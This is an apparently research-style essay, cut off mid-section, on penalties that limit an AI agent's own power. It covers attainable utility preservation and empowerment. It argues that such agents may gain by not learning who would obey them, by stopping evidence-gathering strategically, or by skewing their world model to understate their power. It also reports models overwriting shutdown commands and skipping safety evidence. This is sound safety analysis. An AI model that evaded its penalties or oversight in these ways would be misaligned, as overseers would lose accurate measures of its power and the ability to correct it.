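# Why an AI agent penalized for its own power may gain from a poor model of that power

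## What is a penalty on an agent's own power, and in whose model is it counted?

An own-power penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward according to how much power the agent has or has gained. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Most proposals for such penalties come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the objective is a number called the reward and training shapes the agent to collect as much of it as possible. Power means, roughly, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, computing capacity and cooperative people all give an agent more power, whatever it is trying to do.

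Applying the penalty requires an estimate of the agent's power, which has to come from a model of the world. The natural candidate is the agent's own world model, the learned part of the agent that represents the state of the world and predicts what follows from actions. But if the penalty is calculated from the agent's own model, the agent may gain when that model understates its power. Few authors have addressed this problem directly, but the literature on measuring power includes definitions precise enough to show where it could arise.

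### Why designers would limit power

Researchers call the underlying worry instrumental convergence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) summarizes the argument that a system can usually serve its objective, whatever it is, better with more power and resources, even at people's expense. The paper treats this as a conceptual concern for which experiments offer only proxies. In one experiment, models were told to shut down midway through a series of maths problems, and some models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command.

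Designers also make mistakes when they write rewards. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot. If a badly written reward sends the robot to the wrong place, its designers can fix the reward and lose little. If the robot breaks expensive equipment, or hides from the people who want to correct it, the fix comes too late. A limit on power might keep such errors correctable without a list, made in advance, of everything the agent must not do. But the limit also holds back an agent that would have used the power well.

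In its general form, the penalized objective is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Power(s, a)

where s is the current state of the world, a is the action, R is the reward for the task, and Power is whatever measure the designers have chosen. The weight λ (lambda) sets the rate of exchange between the two. At λ = 0 there is no penalty. If λ is large enough, almost any useful action costs more than it earns, and the agent does best by standing still. Everything else depends on the measure.

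### Attainable utility preservation

The best-developed penalty of this kind is attainable utility preservation (AUP), introduced in the online essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The attainable utility of a goal is the most an agent could expect to achieve toward that goal by pursuing it from now on. If ordinary utility is like the money a person has, attainable utility is like the money that person could make within a year by trying.

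A later version, which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used, takes an average:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The designers choose n auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the task or even random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal i if the agent first takes action a, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the same quantity if it first does nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference between these two values across the goals, whether the action raises or lowers attainable utility. The 2019 version uses a sum instead of an average and divides it by a scale, such as the agent's total attainable utility when idle, so that the arbitrary size of the numbers does not matter.

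The penalty uses the absolute value of each difference, so it counts losses as well as gains. Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, each with an attainable utility of 5 if it does nothing, and an action would change them to 8, 2 and 5. The average attainable utility is still 5, but the average absolute change is 2, so at λ = 0.5 the action reduces the agent's reward by 1. AUP thus penalizes an action that changes what the agent can achieve, even if the agent ends up no more powerful overall.

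The penalty includes gains as well as losses, even though its original purpose was to avoid damage. Turner and his co-authors explain why with the example of a shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve nothing, so hiding in the factory would raise its attainable utilities compared with inaction. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding, but a penalty on absolute differences would penalize it heavily.

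The same paper shows a weakness in the comparison with inaction. Suppose an agent can disable its off-switch in either of its first two steps, and a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch at once gives an attainable utility of 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch one step later. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the act saves the agent from shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues propose running a model forward from both choices, with the agent idle after the first step, and comparing the ends of the two branches, where the agent is running in one and off in the other. This correction works, but it makes the penalty depend on a model that can predict several steps ahead.

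### Empowerment

The other standard measure comes from information theory and needs no list of goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 under the name of empowerment: the most information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action can carry about the resulting state. In symbols,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state the agent observes afterwards, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the available actions. The mutual information I is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. An agent with eight actions that reliably lead to eight distinguishable results has three bits of empowerment. If all eight lead to the same result, or to results that vary at random, it has none. The maximum is taken over what the agent could do, and Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process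 empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, stress that the agent never carries out these probing actions, so empowerment measures potential influence.

Most work on empowerment has the agent seek it. In 2016, Amodei and co-authors considered minimizing an agent's empowerment to limit its side effects, on the intuition that more control tends to bring larger effects. Turner and colleagues, who report the idea, object that empowerment is inappropriately sensitive to how one encodes the agent's actions. Empowerment also doesn't measure how much the agent's choices matter. A reliable switch with two settings gives one bit, whether it controls a desk lamp or the floodgate of a dam. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a related result for assistants meant to empower a human.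 An interface that offers unlimited capacity over details irrelevant to all of the human's possible goals can score higher than one through which the human could attain every one of those goals. A penalty on empowerment could therefore be large for harmless control over details and very small for control of the floodgate.

### Penalties on the level of power and on changes in it

Designers can penalize an agent for how much power it has or for how much an action changes that power. The two penalties give the agent different incentives even when they use the same measure of power.

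With a penalty on the level, the agent is penalized at every step for the power it holds, including power its designers gave it at the start. It therefore has a reason to shed power and, at a high λ, to get rid of itself. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, so an agent that only minimized empowerment would do well to arrange its own shutdown. AUP penalizes changes instead of the level because it was designed to give the agent an incentive to accept shutdown but none to bring it about.

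A penalty on changes does not count the power an agent starts with, and it needs a baseline to compare against. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, a robot whose job is to rescue a vase from disposal might collect its reward and then throw the vase away to return the world to the baseline. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This avoids both problems, but the penalty then never counts an advantage that the agent already has and would keep while idle.

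### How far anyone has implemented them

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of square cells. Each contained one tempting side effect, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, or disabling the off-switch. With as few as five random auxiliary goals, AUP agents could do the task and leave the crate recoverable. The version that learned its values by trial and error, without a model to look ahead, failed in the off-switch world for the reason given above. Finishing the task ended the episode and any further chance of auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly λ, the penalty's weight. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

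In their 2020 work, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger game worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. They scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that its task reward ignored. With a single auxiliary goal, AUP cut side effects to 28% of those of an unpenalized learner on one task and to 39% on another, where it also earned 11% more reward. On a third task, it cut them by only a quarter. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

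These results concern side effects. Neither study measured whether the agent ended up with less power, and the human in the gridworld is only a moving obstacle who does not respond to requests. In the nearest work with several agents, *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) penalize the power that an agent's partners have over it, rather than the agent's own power. They define this power as the reward the agent would lose if a partner turned hostile for one step. In one of their small matrix games, a trusting move earns 3 but lets the partner take all of it away, while a guarded move earns a safe 2. With a penalty of weight λ, the trusting move is worth 3 − 3λ and the guarded move is still worth 2, so the agent switches to the guarded move once λ exceeds 1/3. They tried the method in a few such games and in a simulated kitchen inspired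 by the video game Overcooked. They describe extending measures of an agent's *own* power to settings with several agents as a promising direction, but do not pursue it.

For agents built on large language models, *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) equates power with the set of available tools and limits it with a filter, which constrains the agent but is not part of its reward. None of these works reports a penalty on an agent's own power in a deployed system. That is weak evidence about practice, because developers rarely publish the full objective they train a product on.

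### Other people as part of an agent's power

Outside a gridworld, an agent gets much of what it can do from people. It can send a message, and whether the message moves money or opens a door depends on who reads it. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, makes the point with a team project. If the teammates ask a member what she wants and carry it out without fail, she can achieve the best result there is. If they sabotage her, the same effort on her part gets the worst. Ordinary teams fall somewhere between. The formal definition keeps this dependence. An agent's power is its best expected reward, averaged over the goals it might have, given what the others do:

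POWERᵢ = E over goals [ max over aᵢ of E over others' actions [ Rᵢ ] ]

Hold the agent's own actions fixed and replace saboteurs with helpers, and the number rises.

One reader objected in the comments that, although one can calculate a single agent's power from the state of the world, applying this definition to several agents requires first solving the hard problem of what the others will actually do. Stavrianos avoids this problem by studying equilibria, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. A penalty for use in an office cannot assume an equilibrium, so the objection applies to it.

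Multi-agent versions of empowerment treat other people in two ways. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats other agents' actions as noise on the channel between what an agent does and what happens to it. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) instead measures influence over another agent's behavior. It defines "transfer empowerment" as the capacity of the channel from one agent's action to another agent's later action. An agent has one bit of transfer empowerment over someone who always complies with a yes-or-no request, and zero over someone who always refuses.

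Loyalty here means a person's disposition to do what the agent asks, or to act in its favor unasked, even against instructions from others. Whether unasked help counts as power depends on the measure. A supporter who helps in the same way whatever the agent does adds nothing to the agent's empowerment, because the help carries no information about the agent's choices. The same supporter does raise the attainable utility of any goal that the help serves. AUP may still leave this increase unpenalized, because it is there whether the agent acts or stays idle.

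An invented case shows how much can depend on one fact about people. An office agent deals with two officials, A and B. One is loyal and will do whatever the agent asks, and the other always refuses. Each is the loyal one with probability 1/2. The agent needs one document signed and has time for only one request.

If the agent's model identifies the loyal official, the attainable utility of getting the signature, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, is 1. If it does not, the agent can only guess, and the attainable utility is 1/2. Empowerment, measured only over whether the document gets signed, falls further. An agent that knows whom to ask can bring about either result at will, which is one bit. An agent that does not know can reliably bring about only the absence of a signature, since a request succeeds half the time. Its most informative policy is to ask on 40% of occasions, which yields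 about 0.32 bits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure for humans that happens to agree. It is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities of attaining each possible goal. The squaring makes a choice between two sure outcomes count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. For the uninformed agent, the measure is log₂(1/4 + 1), again about 0.32.

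Those figures depend on how we treat what the agent doesn't know. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a "general" empowerment, which first averages the effects of each action over the possible states of the world and then computes the capacity. The result, 0.32 here, measures what the agent can do with the knowledge it has. We could instead compute the capacity separately for the world in which A is loyal and the world in which B is, then average the two. Salge and colleagues call this kind of quantity the agent's average empowerment. It measures what the agent's situation would permit. In the office it is one bit, whether or not the agent knows who is loyal, because each world has a request that works.

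The example of the officials also shows how the two types of penalty differ. Suppose the agent has one chance to win over the official who refuses. If both officials are loyal, the agent no longer needs to guess, and the attainable utility of a signature rises from 1/2 to 1. A penalty on changes in power is λ/2 for winning that official over and zero for the loyalty that existed before. A penalty on the level of power is λ/2 beforehand and λ afterwards.

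### The model behind the number

In some published toy worlds, the agent's influence over people is a parameter. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, simulates an agent that runs a car factory and is at first rewarded for building petrol cars. After the agent's sixth action, the people in the model change the reward to favor electric cars, unless the agent has lobbied them to delay the decision. Each lobbying action delays it by L time steps, where L is the agent's lobbying power, but builds nine petrol cars instead of the usual ten. Without safeguards, the agent never lobbies at L = 0, lobbies once at L = 0.2, and at L = 2 or above delays the decision for all 25 steps of the simulation. Holtman adds a balancing term that compensates the agent for the change of reward, which removes its motive to lobby at every tested value of L. He does not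 penalize power, but a penalty would be easy to add to his world because L is an explicit parameter, and the agent plans with its true value.

Nobody can look up L for a real ministry, so a model would have to learn it from evidence such as who answers the agent's messages, who approves its requests without reading them, and who has complied when a superior said otherwise. The AUP experiments also differed in how much had to be learned. Most of the planning agents in the 2019 gridworlds had perfect models of how their worlds worked, although they learned the values of the auxiliary goals. In SafeLife, a game without any people in it, learned estimates replaced the true attainable utilities, and Turner and colleagues suspect that some of their weaker results came from auxiliary goals whose values the system had learned badly.

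Researchers who measure power say that the result inherits the faults of the model. Salge and colleagues write that the quality of an agent's world model can skew its empowerment value, so they would rather call that value the agent's approximation of its own empowerment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), who want AI systems to increase human power, compute that power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* from a given model of how people behave when pursuing each of their possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who build on that work, note that their bounds apply to the actual human only as far as the model is accurate. Measuring an agent's power over officials A and B likewise requires a model of what each will do when asked.

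The penalty model is the model used to compute the penalty, whoever owns it. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* it is the agent's own model, and the penalty's expectations are taken over that model's predictions. The 2019 agents that learned by trial and error updated their auxiliary values and their behavior at the same time. In SafeLife, the researchers instead spent a million steps training a network to estimate the auxiliary value, then froze it while the agent trained against the penalty for 3.9 million more, so the agent's later training could not alter the estimate. They present the separation as part of the training procedure and do not discuss it as a safeguard. Freezing the network also would not supply facts it had never learned. If a penalty model cannot distinguish A from B and computes power in the general sense, it assigns the office agent 0.32 bits, regardless of who owns the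 model or what the agent has found out about the two officials.

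## When does an agent gain by not finding out who is loyal to it?

When an office agent learns which of two officials is loyal, its attainable utility for getting a signature rises from 1/2 to 1. If its penalty increases with attainable utility, the agent may do better by never asking. This would be motivated ignorance, which means not knowing something because not knowing it serves one's objective. Whether an agent has a reason to stay ignorant depends on how the penalty changes with the agent's beliefs, and we can work this out exactly for simple penalties.

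### Why free information normally helps

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, which seems to rule out motivated ignorance. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, call the theorem a cornerstone of decision theory and note that Frank Ramsey had proved a special case four decades earlier.

The argument is short. Suppose an agent has to choose an action a without knowing which state s the world is in. Its utility is u(a, s), and its belief is a probability p(s) for each state. If it acts at once, the best it can expect is

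V(p) = max over a of Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

If the agent sees a piece of evidence before it chooses, it can still take the action it would have taken anyway, which is worth V(p) on average. It can also switch if the evidence points to a better action. So the agent can expect at least V(p) from seeing the evidence first, and more if some possible result would lead it to a better choice.

London and Mohseni list three conditions for the theorem besides the evidence being free: the agent's choice must not change the probabilities of the states, the agent must expect to act later as it now plans to, and its probabilities must satisfy some technical requirements. They also report known failures of the theorem. Jack Hirshleifer, for example, showed in 1971 that gathering information can reduce welfare because of how other people respond.

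An own-power penalty undermines a different assumption in the proof, that the agent can ignore what it has learned. The agent can still do so when it chooses an action, but if designers compute the penalty from the agent's beliefs, the agent cannot keep the new knowledge from affecting the penalty. We could equally say that the penalty attaches a loss to evidence that would otherwise carry none, and the calculation would be the same.

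### What learning does to a penalty on average

To see when the price is positive, we need a fact about how beliefs change. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, derives it in a few lines. Let h be a hypothesis, such as "A is the loyal official", and suppose the agent is about to observe either o or its opposite, ¬o. The agent's expected future belief in h is

P(h | o) · P(o) + P(h | ¬o) · P(¬o) = P(h and o) + P(h and ¬o) = P(h)

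So the expected future belief equals the present belief. An agent that expected to become more confident that A is loyal would have reason to be more confident already. If the office agent asks a colleague who names the right official 80% of the time, its belief that A is loyal will move from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the expected belief is still 0.5.

This holds for an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Training can also change what a learned model represents without new evidence, and the derivation does not limit such changes.

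Learning the truth leaves the agent's average belief unchanged but can change its average penalty. Let f(p) be the penalty at belief p, before we multiply it by its weight λ. If f is linear (its graph is a straight line), the average penalty stays the same. If f is convex (its graph curves upward), the average rises. For example, with f(p) = p² and a belief of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 now. Once the agent knows the truth, the penalty is either 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. If f is concave (its graph curves downward), the average falls. With f(p) = √p, it drops from about 0.71 to 0.5. The general rule is Jensen's inequality.

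Write p′ for the agent's belief after learning and E for the average over what it might learn. The net gain from finding out is then

[ E V(p′) − V(p) ] − λ · [ E f(p′) − f(p) ]

Here V counts only task reward, and by Good's theorem the expected gain in task reward from finding out who is loyal is never negative. The agent does better in ignorance if λ times the average rise in the penalty is larger than that gain. This can happen with a convex penalty but never with a linear or concave one. A penalty that treated possible power as actual power would typically be concave, and would give the agent a reason to find out how much power it has.

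### A penalty on the number of loyal officials

The next three examples use invented numbers. In the simplest one, designers penalize the agent by λ times the expected number of loyal officials. The agent knows that exactly one of A and B is loyal but not which one. The expected number is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 before the agent finds out and 1 + 0 = 1 afterward. The penalty is λ in both cases, so the agent has no reason to avoid the information, and if the information helps with the task, the agent has a reason to seek it.

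The result holds even if the number of loyal officials is not fixed. Suppose that A and B are each loyal with probability 1/2, independently. The agent might discover two loyal officials, one or none, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At λ = 3, its penalty would be 6, 3 or 0. The average is 3, the same as its penalty before it looked. Discovering two loyal officials would raise the agent's penalty, but the agent cannot lower its expected penalty by not finding out who is loyal.

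A count does not depend on what the agent knows, so the agent cannot lower it by not finding out who is loyal. But the count leaves out part of what power is, because an agent that knows whom to ask can do more than one that has to guess, even though the count is the same for both. Average empowerment does not depend on what the agent knows either, so it has the same advantage and limitation.

### A penalty on what the agent can achieve

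Now let the penalty be λ times the attainable utility of getting the signature, which is 0.5 if the agent has to guess and 1 if it knows whom to ask. The agent has no chance to find out more before making its one request. Let a signature also be worth 2 in task reward, so that knowing whom to ask adds 1 on average. The agent's total is

- 1 − λ/2 if it does not find out;
- 2 − λ if it does.

The two are equal at λ = 2. Below that weight the agent asks around, and above it the agent prefers to guess.

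An agent under so heavy a penalty can still be useful, because most agents have other work to do. If the signature were its only work, it would rather have no ability at all. But suppose the rest of its work is worth 10 and has nothing to do with the officials. At λ = 3, the agent's total is 10 + 1 − 1.5 = 9.5 if it stays ignorant and 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 if it finds out who would obey it, so it does its other work and never finds out. If the signature is not part of its task and is only one of the goals designers use to measure power, finding out adds nothing to its reward. Then any λ above zero is enough to make it avoid finding out.

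The result in the example holds more generally. Attainable utility is the most an agent can expect to achieve by choosing well, so Good's theorem applies to it. On average, free evidence never lowers the agent's attainable utility for any goal, and raises it whenever the evidence could improve the agent's choices in pursuit of that goal. The same theorem therefore implies that information is valuable for the task and that it increases the penalty. General empowerment behaves the same way, because the capacity of a channel is a convex function of its probabilities. In the office example, empowerment rises from about 0.32 bits to 1 bit.

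The agent gains nothing by avoiding evidence that could not change its choices, because such evidence does not change its attainable utility. If the agent is 70% sure that A is loyal and a rumor could only move that to 60% or 80%, it will ask A in either case, and its attainable utility is 0.7 before and after. If the agent could still find out who is loyal just before making its request, its attainable utility would already include that possibility, so finding out early would raise the penalty by little or nothing.

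### A penalty with a threshold

Designers might prefer a fixed threshold to a sliding scale. For example, the agent could receive a penalty of 10 if the probability that a third official, C, is loyal exceeds 0.5, and no penalty otherwise.

If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that C is loyal, its penalty is 0. Finding out the truth would raise the expected penalty to 3, because there is a 30% chance that C is loyal and the penalty of 10 applies. If the agent thinks the chance is 70%, its penalty is already 10, and finding out would lower the expected penalty to 7, because there is a 30% chance that C is not loyal. The same rule therefore discourages the agent from investigating when it thinks C is probably not loyal and encourages it to investigate when it thinks C probably is.

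An agent that controls how much evidence it gathers can do better still. Starting at 0.7, it can collect small pieces of evidence about C and stop as soon as its belief falls to 0.5. The expected future belief must equal the present one, so if the belief ends at 0.5 with probability q and otherwise climbs to 1, then 0.5q + (1 − q) = 0.7, which gives q = 0.6. The expected penalty falls to 4, compared with 7 for an agent that always investigates to the end. The agent updates correctly on every piece of evidence and lowers its penalty only by choosing when to stop.

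If the same agent's belief is 0.3, it can safely gather any evidence that could not raise that belief above 0.5. It might read C's public statements but avoid making a request that would reveal whether C is loyal.

### Paying for the act of finding out

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in how much an agent can achieve, rather than the amount itself. Turner and colleagues defined it for worlds whose state the agent fully observes, so there is nothing for the agent to find out. To apply AUP in the office, we have to let attainable utility depend on the agent's belief, which goes beyond their paper.

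Suppose a colleague who knows the two officials is about to leave, and the agent can either ask her who is loyal or do nothing. Asking raises the attainable utility of a signature from 0.5 to 1, so the penalty for asking is λ/2. The agent would incur the same penalty for winning over the official who refuses, although designers presumably care much more about the agent changing the office than about it learning a fact about the office.

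The agent incurs this penalty only once, since from the next step on it knows whom to ask even if it does nothing. A penalty on the level of power would penalize the agent for that knowledge at every step. A penalty on changes therefore gives the agent less incentive to stay ignorant in a long task, provided it can use what it learns many times.

The 2019 version of AUP divides the penalty by the agent's attainable utility when idle, which is 0.5 here. This doubles the penalty for asking to λ, so an agent that gains 1 by knowing whom to ask avoids the question when λ exceeds 1 instead of 2. At the default weight in the 2019 experiments, 0.67, it would still ask.

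AUP takes the expected value of asking before the agent hears the answer. A designer might instead compare the agent's attainable utility before and after the answer arrives. Suppose C is the only official, the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to C being loyal, and there is one possible request. The attainable utility of a signature equals the probability that C is loyal, so its expected value is 0.5 whether or not the agent finds out, and AUP assigns no penalty. Once the answer arrives, attainable utility is 1 if C obeys and 0 if C refuses. Both are a change of 0.5, so a penalty on the absolute change would be λ/2 whichever answer the agent gets.

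AUP assigns no penalty to doing nothing, so an agent that never asks incurs no penalty for staying ignorant. But the same rule favors accepting information that arrives by default. If the colleague will tell the agent who is loyal unless it leaves the room, doing nothing leads to an attainable utility of 1. Leaving reduces it to 0.5 and incurs a penalty of λ/2. A penalty on the level of attainable utility doesn't discourage leaving, and the agent might well do so.

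### A precedent in agents that learn their values

Armstrong described a related problem in agents that learn their values from people while they work. Such an agent can often predict the answer to a moral question before asking it, so it might decline to ask, or ask in a way that makes a convenient answer more likely. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. The methods he lists include asking certain people certain questions, waiting until a respondent is tired, and using leading or ambiguous wording.

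Armstrong's example borrows a joke from the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is evenly divided over whether it ought to value cake or death, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out from earlier observations that if it asks, people will tell it that cake is moral. It would then value only cake and bake one, for a utility of 1. If it does not ask, its values remain evenly divided and causing three deaths gives a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it does not ask. In a footnote, Armstrong compares the agent's ignorance to plausible deniability.

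This agent breaks the rule that expected future belief equals present belief, because it knows what it will come to value but does not value it yet. Armstrong therefore considers requiring an agent's expected future values to match its present ones, but shows that this is not enough. Suppose one of two options, cake and death, is easy and the other is hard. The agent can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one, and it will learn which is which before it acts. Without further information, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected utility of 1.5. If a reliable source told it that the moral option is the hard one, it would make one of that instead, for a utility of 1, so it would rather not hear. Its expected values are evenly split between cake and death whether or not it hears this, so the requirement is satisfied. To fix this, Armstrong requires the match to hold conditional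 on every fact as well.

That remedy would not help with the office agent. Its beliefs about A and B already obey the rules of probability, whatever fact we condition on. It avoids the question because of how the penalty curves, and would do so even if it reasoned perfectly.

Armstrong's paper also describes an "indifferent" agent, which neither gains nor loses when its values change in a permitted way. A similar design might work here. Designers could compensate the agent for any increase in its penalty that results from learning something, so that finding out leaves it no worse off. But the penalty would then no longer cover any of the power that comes from knowledge.

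### Strategic ignorance in people

People do avoid information that would make a choice less appealing to them. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007. It is a version of the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money both players receive.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, describe and replicate the design. Option A pays the dictator $6 and option B pays $5. In one version of the game, the recipient gets $1 from A and $5 from B, so the players' interests conflict. In the other version, the recipient's payments are swapped, so A is better for both. When dictators knew their interests conflicted, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

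In the hidden version, a coin toss determined the game, and dictators could click a button to find out for free which one they were playing. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without looking. Among dictators in the game with a conflict, only 37% chose B, half the share in the open version. Everyone in that group who had not looked chose A, while three quarters of those who had looked chose B.

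A dictator who would always choose B if she knew that interests conflicted takes $6 if she never looks. If she looks, she gets $5 or $6 with equal probability, an average of $5.50. Looking therefore costs her 50 cents on average, even though pressing the button is free. Like the agent at a belief of 0.3, she loses nothing by staying in doubt and risks a loss by resolving it.

Larson and Capra tested a simpler explanation, that people didn't bother to click, by replacing the button with two folders, one that revealed the recipient's payments and one that did not. Every dictator had to open one of them, so both choices took equal effort and time. The researchers also arranged the payments so that they could not know who had chosen what. Of the dictators, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. The share choosing B when interests conflicted fell from 78% in the open game to 22% in the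 hidden one. The sample was small, with 27 students as dictators and 27 as recipients. Most dictators who looked and found a conflict still chose the selfish option, unlike in the original experiment, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant.

In the latest meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, 40% avoided information that was easy to get, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information. Grossman and Hua counted 1,492 ignorant participants out of 3,332 (45%) in 14 of the published articles that used the original game. The share ranged from 16% to 73% between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting.

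Much of the variation in how many people stay ignorant depends on what happens if they do nothing. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, 45% of dictators remained ignorant when they had to click to become informed, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. AUP has a similar asymmetry, since it doesn't penalize the agent for information that arrives by default but does penalize it for acquiring or escaping information. The resemblance may end there, because a person also knows how deliberately refusing information looks.

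Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when it is cheaper to acquire or when fairness costs them less, and that in some studies people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money. Not all ignorance in these games is strategic; inattention and limited working memory may explain a sizable portion of it. Outside the standard game, *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* finds that willful ignorance about farming practices increased the consumption of intensively farmed meat in a laboratory and at university canteens. People who preferred to avoid the evidence responded particularly strongly when they received it, but the effect disappeared within two weeks.

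Researchers disagree about why people avoid information this way. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argue in *What's moral wiggle room?* that the 2007 paper never specified its mechanism clearly enough to test. They distinguish three possible motives: people may fear damage to their image, think that fairness norms apply less strongly when the consequences are unclear, or want to avoid guilt. An artificial agent penalized for its own power needs none of these motives to avoid information. The human experiments show that people may avoid learning something when knowing it has a drawback for them, but not how large the effect would be in a system without guilt or a reputation.

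### Tests on language models

Researchers began to test language models for similar behavior in 2026. The closest study, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), introduces a benchmark called SAFE. A model plays a professional who is about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or financial fraud. It can deploy at once or first inspect evidence about a possible problem. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing. Tafveez varied the probability and severity of the problem, the penalty for inspecting the evidence, and the way the prompt presented it to create 900 scenarios, and ran each five times per model.

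When the prompt offered a named report directly, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3, an older OpenAI model, in 48%. Inspection rates rose steeply with the severity of the possible problem and fell as the point penalty for inspecting increased.

A follow-up on 50 scenarios separated the burden of looking from the consequences of knowing. When evidence was free and created no duties, all four models always looked. Tafveez then added a duty to fix any problem found and a warning that this could delay or cancel the deployment. o3's inspection rate fell from 100% to 40% and Sonnet 4.6's fell to 90%, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still looked every time. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 rose to 86% and Sonnet 4.6 to 96%. These percentages do not estimate how often the models avoid evidence in general, since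 Tafveez chose some of the scenarios because their inspection rates had been low earlier.

Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly responding to the effort of looking and the threat to their payoff, rather than avoiding the duties that come with knowledge. This weakens the comparison with people who look away to escape an obligation, but not the concern about own-power penalties, because such a penalty is a threat to the payoff. The concern about the office agent depends on whether a system looks less when looking can reduce its score. In this experiment, o3 clearly did, and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly.

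The models' own explanations do not settle why they skipped the evidence. Another model classified none of their reasons for skipping it as strategic ignorance and nearly all of them as expected-value reasoning. But as Tafveez points out, the sorting procedure gave precedence to expected value whenever an explanation contained a comparison, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. The models also didn't behave much like expected-value maximizers. If an undetected problem always led to failure, inspecting would save 150 points whenever there was a problem, so a 60-point inspection would raise the expected score only if the probability of a problem exceeded 40%. Yet raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% changed the rate of inspection by at most 21 percentage points for any model. The value-of-information calculation may therefore predict the direction of a model's response better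 than its size.

Models can also fail to look without any incentive to avoid the answer. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the harm was revealed only in an email outside the agents' normal path through the task, they opened it in no more than 6% of runs and carried out the harmful action in more than 92%. In the nine runs where they opened the email, they stopped in eight. Reading it would probably have changed what the agents did in the other runs, but nothing in the result suggests that they avoided it for that reason. An overseer who saw an agent neglect the question of who is loyal to it would likewise be unable to tell, from that alone, whether the agent was avoiding the answer or had just failed to look.

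Hua (2026) has also registered a direct version of the human experiment for language models, *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*. The study will give models the dictator game with hidden payoffs to test whether the behavior depends on the kind of self-evaluation that people have. Hua plans at least 40 runs per condition and an end date of December 31, 2026.

None of these studies penalizes a model for its own power, and no published experiment appears to have given a penalized agent the chance to find out who would do as it asks. The points in SAFE are only numbers in a prompt, whereas an own-power penalty would be part of the reward during training. An agent that got more reward when it didn't ask who would obey it could learn not to ask, without calculating that this raises its reward.

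## How can the model itself come to understate the agent's power?

An agent can keep its penalty low by choosing not to ask who is loyal to it. But even when the agent has plenty of evidence, the penalty can be too low if the agent's world model doesn't retain what the evidence shows. The model may be unable to represent the difference between a loyal official and any other. Training may also push the model's predictions of the agent's power below the truth, because lower predictions reduce the penalty. A capable agent might also alter the model on purpose.

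### Warnings in the literature

Naiff and Goel (2023) state the problem most directly in *Low-impact agency*, a review of proposals for AI systems that complete their tasks while changing little else. The proposals include penalties on changes in attainable utility. No agent knows the true laws by which the world changes, so it must compute its impact with its own imperfect world model. They conclude that the agent has an incentive to change this model so that it "believes" its impact is low, whatever happens in the world.

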